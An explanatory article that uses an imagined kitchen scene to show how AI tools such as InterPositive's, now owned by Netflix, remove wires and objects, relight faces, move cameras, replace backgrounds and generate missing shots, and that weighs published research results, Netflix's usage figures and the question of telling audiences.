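The cup's shadow has to move with it. If the lamp is 40 degrees above the tabletop, an 8 cm cup casts a shadow about 9.5 cm long (8 ÷ tan 40°). The old shadow and any old reflection in the varnish have to be removed. *EffectLearner* (2026) describes a system that looks for both. It works out the direction of the light from surrounding objects, inspects the surfaces where a shadow could fall, and separates the target's shadow from others nearby. It accepts a reflection only if the reflection's shape and position fit the object and the two move together.

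All of this has to hold for 96 frames. Even with a video model, the wood grain can vary slightly between frames, so the patch shimmers although each frame looks fine as a still. A new cup can also drift by a pixel or two against the table when the camera moves, and viewers may notice that sooner than a slightly wrong shade of white. *From Understanding to Erasing* (2026) found similar faults in existing removal methods. They generally removed the main body of an object but often left remnants or effects outside the mask, and some produced visible seams and unstable textures.

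The repair becomes much harder if the brother picks up the cup during the take. His hand reaches for the old position, so if the software moves only the cup, his fingers will miss it. *DualEraser* describes a similar case, in which a basketball kept almost the same motion after the system removed the child who was playing with it. Correcting the brother's reach would mean changing how the actor moved his arm, and so changing his performance.

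### A wire on a falling man

For the brother's fall, the crew would conventionally film the kitchen again with nobody in it, which gives the effects artist a "clean plate". The artist covers the wire with wallpaper from the plate, or from a frame in which the wire crossed a different part of the wall. This works well for the background but doesn't help where the wire crosses the stunt performer's hair or jacket, because he was never filmed in exactly that pose without the wire.

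The wire itself is small. At five metres from a 50 mm lens, a 3 mm wire is about five pixels wide in a frame of 4,096 pixels, assuming an image sensor 25 mm across. It also moves while the shutter is open, which blurs it into the wall:

recorded pixel = α × wire + (1 − α) × wall

Here α is the share of the exposure during which the wire covered that pixel. If the wire's brightness is 0.10, the wall's is 0.60 and α is 0.3, the camera records 0.45. Because the blurred pixel still contains light from the wall, a program with good estimates of α and the wire's brightness can recover the wall's brightness: (0.45 − 0.03) ÷ 0.7 = 0.60. Ekin and colleagues point out that many removal methods blank out everything under the mask before they start, which discards this partial information and forces the model to invent a replacement. They are mainly concerned with see-through objects, but the same information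 would be lost with a blurred wire.

Motamed, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, describe a more ambitious kind of removal. Most of them work at Netflix, and the paper appeared a month after the company bought InterPositive. Their system tries to generate the scene as it would have happened without the object. It works in four steps:

1. The user clicks on the object, and a segmentation model turns the clicks into a mask for every frame.
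2. A vision-language model, which handles pictures and text together, lists the other objects that the removal would affect. It also marks on a coarse grid where those objects would go instead.
3. The software combines this information into a mask with four values: remove, change, both, and leave alone.
4. A diffusion model generates the new clip. If the vision-language model expects a lot of new motion, the system makes a second pass to stop moving objects from bending or stretching.

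Motamed and colleagues started from an open video model that other researchers had already adapted for removing objects. They trained it further on about 6,400 pairs of simulated clips. About 1,900 pairs showed objects colliding or falling, and the rest showed people handling things. For each pair, they simulated the scene once with the object or person and once without. Affleck says InterPositive also took an open model and trained it further on purpose-made footage, but that is not evidence that his company's tools use *VOID*.

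*VOID* tested its system on 75 real clips. Each of 25 viewers saw five of the clips. For each one, they compared the results of seven systems in random order and picked the result that best showed how the scene should look after the removal. *VOID* won 64.8% of the 125 choices. Runway, a commercial editor, won 18.4%, and Generative Omnimatte, the removal system that supplied *VOID*'s starting weights, won 11.2%. In one clip, rival systems removed a kettlebell from a pillow but left the pillow squashed. The lead is large enough to be convincing despite the small panel. But many of the clips involved collisions or objects that had lost their support, which the system was built to handle, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary removals.

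Removing a stunt wire is an awkward case for this approach. *VOID* learned to make an object fall when the person holding it is removed. By the same logic, removing the wire should stop the brother from flying backwards. The director wants to remove the wire, its shadow and its pull on the jacket, but keep the motion it gave the body. An artist might get this by marking the jacket as "change" and the rest of the man as "leave alone". The published examples involve dominoes, balloons and spinning tops, so it's unclear how well this would work on a stunt.

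The shadow is easier to remove than the pull on the jacket. A shadow dims the wallpaper but leaves its pattern in place. If the wall's brightness drops from 0.60 to 0.42 in the shadow, dividing by 0.7 restores it in the middle, where the dimming is even. Finding the whole shadow and its soft edges is the hard part. The harness pulls the jacket into folds that no brightness correction can remove, so the model has to generate new folds and keep them moving naturally with his body for the whole fall. Hair is harder still, because the wire can press down or drag strands that would otherwise have moved separately. The dailies show what the jacket is made of and how it creases when he sits down, but not how it would have moved in this fall without a harness.

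Ekin and colleagues measured how much harder these side effects are to remove than the objects. Their test has 180 pairs of clips, each pair showing a scene with and without an object. They filmed 90 of the pairs with a camera on a tripod, removing the object between recordings. For the other 90, they used Google's Veo 3 video model to make an empty scene and then add an object. The masks covered only the object, so each system had to find the shadows and other traces itself. Gemini 3.1, a general AI model, compared each result with the clean clip and scored the removal of the object and of its effects separately. The table gives the six best systems' average scores (higher is better), with an example of each effect from the kitchen.

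| Effect | Example in the kitchen | Object removed | Effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translucency | A drinking glass in front of the wallpaper | 3.26 | 2.70 |
| Shadow | The wire's shadow on the wall | 3.50 | 2.52 |
| Reflection | The wire in the window pane | 3.33 | 2.45 |
| Light from the object | A table lamp's glow | 3.55 | 2.25 |
| Physical traces | Cloth pulled by the harness | 3.49 | 2.14 |
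| Steam | Steam from the coffee | 3.24 | 2.03 |

The systems did worse on the effect than on the object in every row. They scored much lower on physical traces, such as footprints, ripples and objects knocked out of place, than on shadows, which fits the difference between the jacket and the wall. The best system, EffectErase, scored 4.02 for objects and 3.16 for effects. DiffuEraser's results were the closest to the clean clips pixel by pixel, but it scored only 2.63 for effects. A shadow may cover a small part of the frame, so a system can leave it in and still match nearly all the pixels.

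The AI judge is a reasonable substitute for human viewers. On 20 videos, its scores for effects had a correlation of 0.73 with the average human rating, compared with 0.79 between human raters. The test conditions were probably easier than those on a film, though, because the real clips were shot with a fixed camera, whereas stunts are often filmed with a moving one. The generated clips also depend on Veo 3 to add believable shadows and traces, although the researchers checked each pair by hand.

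Lucy Edit, which works from text instructions alone, scored lowest, with 1.44 for objects and 1.55 for effects. That gives some support to Affleck's preference for tools that don't rely on prompts, since it helps to show the software exactly where a wire is when removing it.

### A face in changing light

At two o'clock, sunlight from the kitchen window falls on one side of the sister's face and leaves the other side dark. By five the gaffer has added lamps to make up for the fading daylight, and they light both sides of her face. The editor wants to use takes from both times.

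The crew could have waited for the right light or come back another day. In post-production, the job usually goes to the colourist. To see how far ordinary grading can go, it helps to split the picture into two parts. For a matte surface, and with brightness values that are proportional to the light, a good approximation is

image = surface reflectance × illumination

Reflectance is the share of light that a surface sends back, and illumination is the light that reaches it. Suppose the lit and shadowed sides of her face have brightnesses of 0.40 and 0.10 in the first take, a ratio of 4:1, and 0.40 and 0.20 in the second, a ratio of 2:1. If the colourist multiplies the whole second picture by some number k, the ratio stays 2:1, so no value of k can match both sides to the first take. Setting k to 0.5, for example, corrects the shadowed side but reduces the lit side to 0.20.

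If her skin has a reflectance of 0.5, the light reaching the two sides was 0.80 and 0.20 in the first take, and 0.80 and 0.40 in the second. To match them, the software has to halve the light on one side and leave the other alone. (The 4:1 face also looks more severe, so the choice between them may be a creative decision too.)

Instead of changing the whole image uniformly, colourists can apply a contrast curve that leaves 0.40 where it is and lowers 0.20 to 0.10, which corrects both sides of the face. But if she is wearing a grey cardigan with a reflectance of 0.25, and its front is in the full light of 0.80, its brightness is also 0.20. The curve will halve that too, although it was already correct. To avoid this, the colourist can draw a soft-edged shape around the shadowed side of her face, darken only what is inside, and have software move the shape with her face. This is routine and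 often good enough, but it starts to fail when she turns her head, because the edge of a real shadow slides across her nose and cheek while the shape stays fixed to her face.

The cardigan also shows why relighting is difficult for software. Her shadowed cheek and the cardigan have the same brightness, but it comes from 0.50 × 0.40 for the cheek and 0.25 × 0.80 for the cardigan. The camera records only the product, 0.20, and the software has to estimate both factors. A model trained on many faces and fabrics can make a good guess, but more than one pair of values fits the picture.

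The film's other takes can narrow it down. Her skin reflects the same share of light at two o'clock and at five, so dividing one take by the other cancels the reflectance:

0.20 / 0.10 = (0.50 × 0.40) / (0.50 × 0.20) = 2

The light on that cheek was therefore twice as strong in the second take, whatever her skin's reflectance. For this to work across the whole face, the software has to match each point in one take to the same point in the other, and her head has to be at nearly the same angle in both. The formula also leaves out shiny surfaces. The highlights in her eyes and on the glazed cup are reflections of the lamps, so they should move if the light comes from somewhere else.

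Researchers at the University of Southern California have applied this separation. USC Viterbi's *Bringing Digital Light to Live-Action Filmmaking* (2025) describes a method for aspiring filmmakers. AI models infer the material properties of each frame, so the filmmaker can relight it with synthetic lights instead of tinting the whole picture.

*Lux Post Facto* (Mei, He and colleagues, 2025), from Netflix's Eyeline Studios with Johns Hopkins University, describes a system for relighting faces in recorded video. One diffusion model removes the lighting from the recorded clip, producing a flat-lit version that approximates the reflectance. A second model generates the relit clip from the flat-lit version and a map of how much light should come from each direction. In the example, the first model would ideally turn 0.40 and 0.20 into 0.50 and 0.50, and the second would turn those into 0.40 and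 0.10.

Researchers photographed 67 people on a stage with 110 lamps, switching on one lamp at a time. Because light adds up, a computer can work out how a face would look under almost any lighting by adding weighted copies of these photographs. If one lamp contributes 0.03 to a cheek's brightness and another 0.05, doubling the first and halving the second gives a brightness of 0.06 + 0.025 = 0.085.

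The people on the stage held still, so the researchers added 15,000 clips of people talking under unknown lighting. They used a simpler model to remove the lighting from each clip, then trained the relighting model to restore the original lighting to the whole clip, given the flat-lit version and one original frame. Without these clips, the relighting model produced blurry results when people moved.

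That exercise resembles the editor's problem, since a frame from the two o'clock take could give the model the target lighting. But in training, the reference frame always came from the same clip as the correct output. The published comparisons control the light with maps, so they don't test how well a frame from another take or camera angle would work.

Mei and colleagues measured accuracy on still pictures of seven people whom they had kept out of the training data. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is

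PSNR = −20 × log₁₀(typical error)

*Lux Post Facto* scored 24.62, against 22.44 for Total Relighting and 19.87 for SwitchLight. Those scores correspond to typical errors of about 6%, 8% and 10% of the full brightness range. Even a 6% error could be visible when the editor cuts from a relit face to an unaltered one.

For real video, nobody has a recording of the same performance under the desired light, so the researchers compared the results by eye and measured how steady the lighting was. On one set of head videos, their system scored 0.045 for instability, against 0.082 for SwitchLight. They caution that this set has few people and few large movements.

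The system also trains on frames of 512 by 768 pixels, less than a twentieth of the pixels in a 4K film frame. It can lose detail in accessories that partly cover the face, and it cannot produce the shadows that other objects cast on the face. These results date from March 2025, and later systems such as *FlashRelight* (2026) tackle the same task, so current methods may well be better.

Eyeline also uses AI to change lighting after an actor has performed a scene. Its vice-president, Mohsen Mousavi, told a 2026 conference in Turin that generative models can do 60 to 70% of a job, but that the remaining 30% is what matters in film, according to *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, the Russian site Фильм Про's summary of a Variety report.

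In the kitchen, part of that remainder might be the window frame's shadow, which falls across the sister's face at two o'clock and is gone by five. *Lux Post Facto* could not add it. A film-specific model might do better, since the dailies include that shadow on her face. TheWrap lists correcting lighting among the fixes InterPositive specialises in, but the company has not shown a relit shot next to the original.

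## Making images that were not filmed: reframing, backgrounds and missing shots

Affleck says that besides removing wires and relighting existing shots, filmmakers can use the tools to reframe a shot, improve its background or get a shot they missed. InterPositive seems to have planned for these uses from the start. In Netflix's announcement, Affleck lists missing shots and background replacements among the production problems that the company's first model learned to handle.

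Reframing usually needs the least generated imagery, since most of the picture already exists. A new background can fill much of the frame, and the model may have to generate almost all of a missing shot.

### Cropping a shot and moving its camera

The simplest way to reframe a shot is to crop it. If the editor wants the sister larger in the frame, software cuts off the edges and enlarges the rest. The only loss is resolution. If a film is shot and finished at 4,096 pixels wide, cropping a shot to half its width leaves 2,048, and software has to estimate three of every four pixels in the enlarged frame. Ordinary enlargement blends neighbouring pixels, which looks soft. AI enlargement adds likely detail, such as separate eyelashes. A production that shoots at 8,192 pixels wide can crop to half the width without enlargement.

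But a crop can't show what is behind the sister. For that, the camera has to move, and near objects then move across the frame more than distant ones. For a small sideways move,

shift on the sensor = focal length × camera movement ÷ distance

Suppose the sister is standing two metres from a camera with a 50 mm lens, and an open door behind her shows the wall at the end of the hall, ten metres from the camera. If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, her image shifts by 50 × 100 ÷ 2,000 = 2.5 mm on the sensor, and the image of the wall shifts by 50 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 mm. The difference is 2 mm, or about 230 pixels on a sensor that is 36 mm wide and records 4,096 pixels across. A strip of wall that wide comes into view along one side of her, and the camera never recorded it from its original position. The strip covers 40 cm of the wall itself. If the door were shut and the wallpaper behind her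 were four metres from the camera, the strip would be about 140 pixels wide.

The new camera also shows about three degrees further round the sister. If it moved a metre and turned to keep her in frame, the angle would be about 27 degrees, and much of the far side of her face could be new.

Other takes can often show the missing wall, just as they can show the table under a misplaced cup. Her cheek is harder to replace because another take may show it from the right angle but at a different moment, perhaps with a different expression. Only a second camera running at the same time would have recorded her cheek from the new angle at that moment.

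If no usable footage exists, the model has to make up the missing part. It will probably extend the wall plausibly, even if the sister was blocking the view of a coat hook or a light switch.

### How well software can move a camera

Researchers have worked a great deal on this problem in the past two years. *Vista4D* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Netflix and Eyeline Labs for "reshooting" an existing clip from a new camera position. TheWrap reported that InterPositive is joining Netflix's Eyeline division, but there is no evidence that InterPositive's tools use Vista4D.

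*Vista4D* estimates how far away each pixel in a clip is and turns the clip into a cloud of coloured points in three dimensions. It separates moving things from static ones and keeps the static points for the whole clip, so a patch of wall that appears in frame 10 can be used in frame 40. The user chooses a new camera path, and the software draws the cloud as seen along that path, leaving holes where it has no points. A diffusion model receives this rough drawing, a map of the holes and the original clip, and generates the new clip.

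The model generates the whole picture again, including the parts the camera recorded, so that it can correct errors in the estimated distances. These distances are never exact, and an error of a few centimetres that is invisible from the front can bend the sister's nose when the software draws her from the side. If the model kept the recorded parts and filled in only the holes, the nose would stay bent. *Beyond Inpainting* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Inpainting Trap" and says that methods that fall into it produce inconsistent subjects and poorer pictures. *Vista4D* does not let the user set how far the model may depart from the point cloud to correct it, which its developers list as a limitation.

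Lin and colleagues tested their system against five others on 110 combinations of a clip and a new camera path. They also asked 42 people to choose the best result for 30 of the combinations.

| Measure | *Vista4D* | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the camera's rotation (lower is better) | 4.65 | 4.75 |
| Mismatch with the original scene's geometry (lower is better) | 7.5 | 13.0 |
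| Viewers' choice for preserving the original content | 67% | 16% |
| Viewers' choice for following the camera path | 68% | 11% |
| Viewers' choice for overall fidelity | 77% | 11% |

*Vista4D* has only a tiny advantage in camera rotation, but viewers preferred it by a wide margin. Two of the other systems beat it on some automatic measures of picture quality. Lin and colleagues explain that those systems often kept the camera close to its original position instead of following the new path, which makes a good picture much easier to produce.

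A harder test used scenes filmed by several synchronised cameras, so the researchers could compare a generated view with a real one. *Vista4D* had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 14.14, and the next best system had 13.06. Those scores mean typical errors of about 20% and 22% of the full brightness range, compared with 6% for the relighting system *Lux Post Facto* on its own test. The measure is harsh on moved cameras, because if striped wallpaper is half a stripe out of place, nearly every pixel is wrong even though the image may look fine. Even so, a generated view can be convincing without accurately showing what a camera in that position would have recorded.

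Other systems have improved accuracy and speed. *Track2View* (2026) tracks individual points, such as a button on the sister's cardigan, and works out where each should appear in both the old view and the new one. On 400 videos, it reduced camera rotation errors by 30 to 65% and position errors by 61 to 72% compared with leading alternatives. *FlashRender* (2026) produces a new camera move within seconds, using four passes through its network and a twenty-fifth of the usual sampling computation. At that speed, a director could try several angles while sitting with the editor.

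Newly uncovered areas are still a weak point. *WorldForge V2* (2026) reports that when the viewpoint changed a lot, competing methods more often produced flattened shapes, floating structures or implausible content in those areas. All these comparisons come from the teams that built the winning systems, so they are better evidence of progress than of which system is best.

Most of the published work also uses resolutions far below those of cinema. The *Vista4D* tests used frames of 672 by 384 pixels, about 3% of the pixels in a 4K film frame, and its developers trained it on clips of 49 frames, or about two seconds of film. SierpinskiCam, one of the systems listed in *CamWorldQA* (2026), produces 81 frames at 832 by 480. InterPositive has not disclosed its tools' limits on resolution or clip length.

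Filmmakers who already use AI want better camera control. *Generative AI for Film Creation* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 artists, who rated camera control 6.35 out of 7 for importance but rated current tools at 4.71. The researchers point out that a real camera move involves a starting position, a path through space, a focal length and a depth of field, which are hard to describe in a prompt. The tools have probably improved since then, but the survey supports InterPositive's decision to label its training footage with lenses and camera moves.

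Other footage from the shoot could also help fill the missing areas. Lin and colleagues write that video models have to "hallucinate pixels not existent in the source video", but that filmmakers often have more footage of the same place, including other angles from the set. Their system can combine those frames with the original clip in one point cloud. For the sister's shot, a take that shows the end of the hall could fill the 230-pixel strip with the real wall. In one example, extra footage makes the surroundings more faithful, but the researchers don't measure how much invented detail it prevents.

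### Replacing or extending a background

The kitchen set has a blue screen outside its window, and the director wants a garden there. First, the software has to separate the sister from the screen. A strand of her hair may cover only 30% of a pixel, so that pixel should end up as 30% hair and 70% garden. The screen makes this fairly easy because its colour is known and nothing else in the shot is that colour. Without a screen, the software has to estimate the hair's share of each pixel from the picture alone.

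The garden then has to look as if it were really outside. If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, the window frame, four metres away, shifts by about 140 pixels, while a fence 20 metres away should shift by only 28. If the software attached a flat picture to the window, the fence would shift as far as the frame and look like part of a poster.

The focus also has to match. With a 50 mm lens at f/2 focused on the sister at two metres, each point on the fence should spread into a disc about 65 pixels across. This blur makes the job easier because it hides the individual leaves. A wide shot with everything in focus needs a much more detailed garden.

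The lighting in combined shots may also not match. If the sun in the garden comes from the left and the light on the sister's face comes from the right, one of them has to change, which may require relighting. Lin and colleagues inserted a rhinoceros, filmed in sunlight that fell through leaves, into a funeral procession under an overcast sky. The model generated a patch of dappled light around the animal and left the mourners in soft shadow. This blends the two convincingly, but it adds light that was not on the ground when the camera filmed it.

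How much of a background the model generates depends mainly on whether someone films a real one. For example, if somebody films a real garden from the right height with a similar lens, the model may only need to generate the edges and do the blending. Visual effects artists have long worked this way. If nobody films a garden, the model can generate all of it.

Extending a set usually relies partly on what the crew filmed and partly on other sources. If the kitchen set has no ceiling and the director wants a lower, wider view, the wallpaper can continue upwards from the footage, but the ceiling and its lamp have to come from somewhere else.

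The Next Web wrote that InterPositive's model can replace a background without the visual inconsistency common in compositing, but the company has not published an example to check this against. Beverly Boy says the patent filings describe shooting "close to home" while getting the look of distant locations, as part of an argument for saving money on locations and extras.

Production consultant Jason Fisher, a former head of production at Disney+, expects a "gray stage" method, according to Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix*. Actors would perform on a stripped-down soundstage, and AI would add the backgrounds, extras and lighting later. This method would lose much of the benefit of a film-specific model. If the crew never builds a kitchen set, for example, the dailies won't contain its wallpaper for the model to learn from. The production would have to supply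 pictures of a kitchen separately or rely on the kitchens in the model's earlier training.

### A close-up nobody filmed

Suppose the crew films the brother's close-up for the first page of the scene but loses daylight before filming the moment he hears that his sister has sold the house. The editor has the wide shot of the whole scene and the brother's earlier close-ups. No Film School gives a similar example of missing coverage, in which the crew forgot to get a shot before sunset.

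The editor could stay on the sister, or use the brother's reaction to an earlier line. Editors often borrow reactions this way, and the audience sees a real performance, but one given in response to a different line. InterPositive has not explained how its tools would create a new shot instead, but the published methods suggest a likely process.

The editor would choose three seconds of the wide shot, or 72 frames, and specify a position and lens for the new camera. The software can work out from the wide shot where the brother is sitting, when he turns his head, how he holds the cup and which side the light comes from. The close-up has to match these details because the editor will cut between the two shots. The software can then build a rough view from the new position and use other takes to fill in the wall behind him.

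His face is the difficult part. If his head is 22 cm tall and the wide shot uses a 25 mm lens from five metres away, the head is 25 × 220 ÷ 5,000 = 1.1 mm tall on the sensor, or about 125 pixels. In a close-up with a 75 mm lens from 1.5 metres, it would be 11 mm, or about 1,250 pixels. The new face is ten times as tall and wide, so it needs 100 pixels for every one that the wide shot recorded. If the wide shot shows him from the side, it may have recorded nothing of his far cheek.

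His eyeline, the direction in which he appears to be looking, is also uncertain. If he turns his eyes by five degrees, each pupil moves about 1 mm, which would be six pixels in the close-up but only about 0.6 of a pixel in the wide shot. At a distance of 1.5 metres, five degrees is the difference between looking his sister in the eye and looking at her chin. The wide shot can't reliably show which he did. A slight tightening of his mouth is just as hard to recover.

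A film-specific model can narrow the possibilities. It has trained on his earlier close-ups, which show his stubble, his teeth and how his face looks in this light, so it should be able to reproduce his likeness. *Virtually Being* (2025), another Eyeline project, supports this. It fine-tuned open video models on recordings of performers from several angles and reported that the models preserved people's identities well in new views. Those performers came to a studio for the purpose, but dailies may show a face from far fewer angles.

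The model still has to choose an expression. Roughly speaking, a model that has learned its footage well will produce each one with

probability ∝ share of the training footage × fit with the wide shot

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose the brother's close-ups show him calm 70% of the time, angry 20% and hurt 10%. In the wide shot, his face fits calm and hurt equally well and anger badly. With invented numbers for the fit, the result is:

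| Expression | Share of footage | Fit with wide shot | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 83% |
| Hurt | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 12% |
| Angry | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5% |

The model is seven times as likely to make him look calm as hurt, although nothing in the wide shot favors either expression. It prefers calm because he spent the first page of the scene quietly drinking coffee. The director can ask for several versions and pick the hurt one, or describe the expression to the model. Either way, the audience will see a reaction that the actor may never have given.

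Speaking about the tools in general, Affleck said in Netflix's video that the tool is "not a way of imposing a new set of reactions", because it trains on the character the actor has already built, TheWrap reported. That training should make a wildly out-of-character reaction less likely, but it can't recover how the actor reacted to a particular line. A generated close-up of a face is also hard to reconcile with his promise to focus on techniques "rather than performances".

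Many missing shots don't involve a face. A close shot of the coffee cup should be much easier to make than a shot of a face, since the cup has no expression and the dailies probably show it from several sides. An aerial view of the house would be very hard if the crew filmed only the kitchen and the front door, because nothing in the dailies would show the roof. Beverly Boy says the filings list aerial photography, close shots of objects and reshoots among the work that AI could replace or reduce.

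### "Something from nothing"

Affleck's statement that the tools are not about "generating something from nothing" could mean either that no image starts from a text prompt alone or that the tools create no new image content. Press accounts have tended not to distinguish between the two meanings.

His own explanation fits the claim about prompts. The Next Web quotes him as saying that people think of AI as typing "something into a computer" and getting a movie. According to Jon Peddie Research, his original statement continues, "You are building a model from your own material." Netflix's chief product and technology officer, Elizabeth Stone, likewise told TheWrap that the tools don't turn text prompts into video. These statements are about what the filmmaker starts with, so text could still help guide the result, as it does in many editing tools.

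Some reports come close to making the stronger claim that nothing is invented. No Film School relayed the point that InterPositive is not a generative AI video company, and The Next Web contrasted working on dailies with generating imagery from scratch. Bloomberg wrote more carefully that the tool is for a film in post-production, not for creating a new one from scratch.

| Task | Does it start from text alone? | Does the model invent image content? |
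|---|---|---|
| Cropping | No | No, unless AI adds detail to the enlarged picture |
| Moving the camera | No | Yes, wherever no footage shows what the new view uncovers |
| Replacing a background | No, since the actors are already on film | Little if someone films the new background, a great deal if not |
| Creating a missing shot | No, if it builds on the film's footage | Yes, including the expression if the shot shows a face |

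These answers only describe the tasks, because nobody outside InterPositive has published a test of how its tools handle them. The company's patents also refer to generating video. The main claim of US patent 12,322,036, as Prosecution Insights reproduces it, describes improving the "realism and quality of generated video content". Beverly Boy's list of international applications includes one titled "AI-driven generation of video content meeting professional film standards".

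Affleck's phrase "your own material" also fits some tasks better than others. It fits the strip of hall wall if that strip appears in another take. The roof in the aerial view would come mostly from footage that other people shot, which the base model learned from before InterPositive trained it.

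## What is known from films that have used the tools

Press reports link InterPositive's tools to two films, Affleck's thriller *Animals*, which Netflix released on 9 October 2026, and a David Fincher film starring Brad Pitt. Netflix has published figures on how widely its productions use generative AI, but the figures cover many kinds of software.

### *Animals*, the Fincher film and others

Affleck directed and co-wrote *Animals*, in which he also plays the lead, according to Netflix Tudum's *In Animals, Ben Affleck and Kerry Washington Face a Mysterious Threat* (2026). At Bloomberg's Screentime conference, nine days before the release, he said he had used AI "for lots of things" in the film but was hesitant "to point out what they are". He explained that filmmakers try to foster an illusion of reality, and compared disclosure to a magician telling the audience about the extra bunny before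 the show, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026). Фильм Про, drawing on a Deadline report, added that AI had let the production work faster, mainly in post-production, and do things it otherwise could not have done.

Affleck did not name InterPositive in these remarks. The A.V. Club assumed that he meant its tools, which is probably right, since he founded the company and still advises Netflix. In another interview that week, he also went from talking about InterPositive's dataset to describing "a discrete set of tools" that Netflix offers its filmmakers. But a film is made with software from many companies, and plenty of it now uses AI, so "lots of things" may include work done with other tools.

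The story doesn't need obvious effects, which suits software for repairing shots but makes it hard for viewers to guess which shots Affleck meant. His "things" could include both an erased cable and a close-up that nobody filmed, and the model generates far more of the image in the close-up.

Affleck was apparently willing to say more to TheWrap, which interviewed him a few days before the release of *Animals*. Chitwood (2026), in *Ben Affleck on ‘Radically’ Reworking ‘Animals’*, listed "what he used AI for" in the film among the subjects they discussed.

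Affleck also told the conference that *Animals* was a good example of using AI ethically "because it's a very human movie". This reason is weak because it describes the story, and a film about a frightened family could be just as human if software had generated half the close-ups. *Ben Affleck explains his 'simple' approach to AI* quotes better reasons he gave The Hollywood Reporter. He said the tools were not about "making fake people or replacing anybody", and that he wouldn't use anything that had learned from copyrighted work. The second claim is hard to reconcile with starting from an open model that another developer had trained. He added that people who actually make films get "way better results" from the technology and that his team had done so, though he was judging his own tools.

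The Fincher film is the only reported case of a named director other than Affleck using the tools. Moneywise, which attributes the news to Bloomberg, doesn't specify what he used them for. The film is almost certainly Fincher's sequel to Quentin Tarantino's *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*, with Pitt as Cliff Booth. LaineyGossip's *Netflix loves Ben Affleck* describes it as a Netflix film with an exclusive cinema run over the 2026 holidays. Booth is a stuntman, so the crew may have had many wires to remove, but that is a guess. Fincher has a reputation for being exacting about images, so his interest is modest evidence that the tools are good enough for a serious film. The evidence is limited because he could have used them on only one trial shot, and because Netflix both distributes the film and owns the tools.

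A third report is too vague to count. The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means* reported in May that Netflix had begun using "its technology" to generate scenes for some original productions. "Its" could refer to InterPositive or to Netflix, which was using other generative AI before the purchase. Gizmodo listed two examples from Netflix's October 2025 letter to shareholders, and Netflix named three more productions in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter*, published on 16 July 2026.

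| Production | Reported use | Who reported it | Tool named |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animals* | "Lots of things", mainly in post-production | Affleck | AI |
| Fincher's film with Brad Pitt | No task given | Bloomberg, according to Moneywise | InterPositive |
| *The American Experiment* (US) | 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage | Netflix and Sarandos | Generative AI |
| *Glory* (India) and *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* (Brazil) | "Highly complex sequences" | Netflix | Generative AI |
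| *Happy Gilmore 2* | Making actors look younger | Netflix, according to Gizmodo | AI |
| *Billionaires' Bunker* | Concept art | Netflix, according to Gizmodo | AI |

The last two productions probably didn't use InterPositive's software. Both came before the sale, and neither task is on Affleck's list. Concept art also comes before the shoot, when there are no dailies to train a model on.

Netflix gave crowds, historical battles and establishing shots as examples of the work on the three titles in its July letter, but did not say which title each came from. The crowds may well be from *Brasil 70*, which is about the 1970 World Cup. The examples are bigger jobs than most on Affleck's list, though there is some overlap, because a crowd at the back of a stadium is part of the background.

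### What Netflix's figures count

Netflix wrote in July that productions had used generative AI workflows in "roughly 300 of our titles" in 2026, with most of the work in post-production. Each title counts once, however many of its shots AI changed, and Netflix did not state a minimum amount of use. It described the work as running from "concept and pre-visualization" to delivery, so a series might count because a designer used AI to sketch a kitchen, even if no AI image reached the screen. Netflix also did not give the total number of titles, so readers cannot work out what percentage used AI.

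InterPositive's tools almost certainly account for only a few of the 300. Netflix announced the purchase 19 weeks before the letter. If every title had received its own model in that time, InterPositive's 16 employees would have had to build nearly 16 a week, or about one each. That might be possible if training is highly automated, but it doesn't fit with Sarandos's "early days" remark that month. Netflix didn't mention InterPositive in its account of the 300 titles.

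In October, a Netflix executive cited the same figure of some 300 productions, according to The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* (2026). The July count covered only about half the year, so the executive was probably repeating it.

Sarandos was more specific about *The American Experiment*, a five-episode documentary. Its 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage took half the time and half the money, according to Fortune (2026). That is a substantial amount of effects work, 24,480 frames at 24 frames a second, and about 7% of the series if the episodes run about 50 minutes each. But "AI-enhanced" could mean that software added distant soldiers to a filmed re-enactment, or that it made nearly everything in the shot.

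The savings in time and money may be one saving that Sarandos expressed in two ways. Most of the cost of effects is labour:

labour cost = number of artists × weeks × weekly pay

Ten artists paid $3,000 a week each cost $600,000 over 20 weeks. If they finish in ten weeks, they cost $300,000, so doubling their speed alone halves the cost. Computing and software licences would add to both totals.

Both halves also depend on what Netflix compared them with. Studios don't make 17 minutes of a documentary twice to compare costs, so the conventional cost has to be an estimate, perhaps from an effects company's bid or from similar sequences in older productions. A high estimate would make the saving look larger.

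Netflix also claimed that some productions would have had to leave out key shots and sequences without generative AI. Fortune reported a slightly weaker claim from Sarandos, that they would have had to scale such shots back because they lacked the money or the time. Suppose a battle scene costs $2 million by conventional methods and $1 million with AI. A production that would have paid the $2 million saves $1 million. A production that would have cut the scene spends an extra $1 million to include it, so it shouldn't be counted as a saving.

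None of these figures is a count of shots. Even if they were all accurate, they would be very weak evidence of whether InterPositive's tools can match a cup to a wide shot or relight a face.

### Whether to tell the audience

Affleck argues for secrecy partly because some viewers who know that a film contains generated images will look for them during the kidnapping scenes instead of following the story. He told The Hollywood Reporter that if people can tell what the tool did, "you've ruined it", just as with a bad visual effect.

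Industry custom also supports Affleck's position. Effects artists have erased wires for decades without an on-screen caption. Affleck said on Joe Rogan's podcast in January that AI would be "a tool just like visual effects", according to Gizmodo, and if so, it's hard to see why it needs a special announcement. A rule that singled out AI would also be difficult to write. A Duke University article on AI in post-production says that AI and ordinary computer-generated imagery are increasingly hard to separate, and that some AI effects were in use before audiences knew about them. If using AI to trace outlines around actors, as artists now do, were enough to require a label, nearly every film with effects would carry one, and viewers would learn nothing from it.

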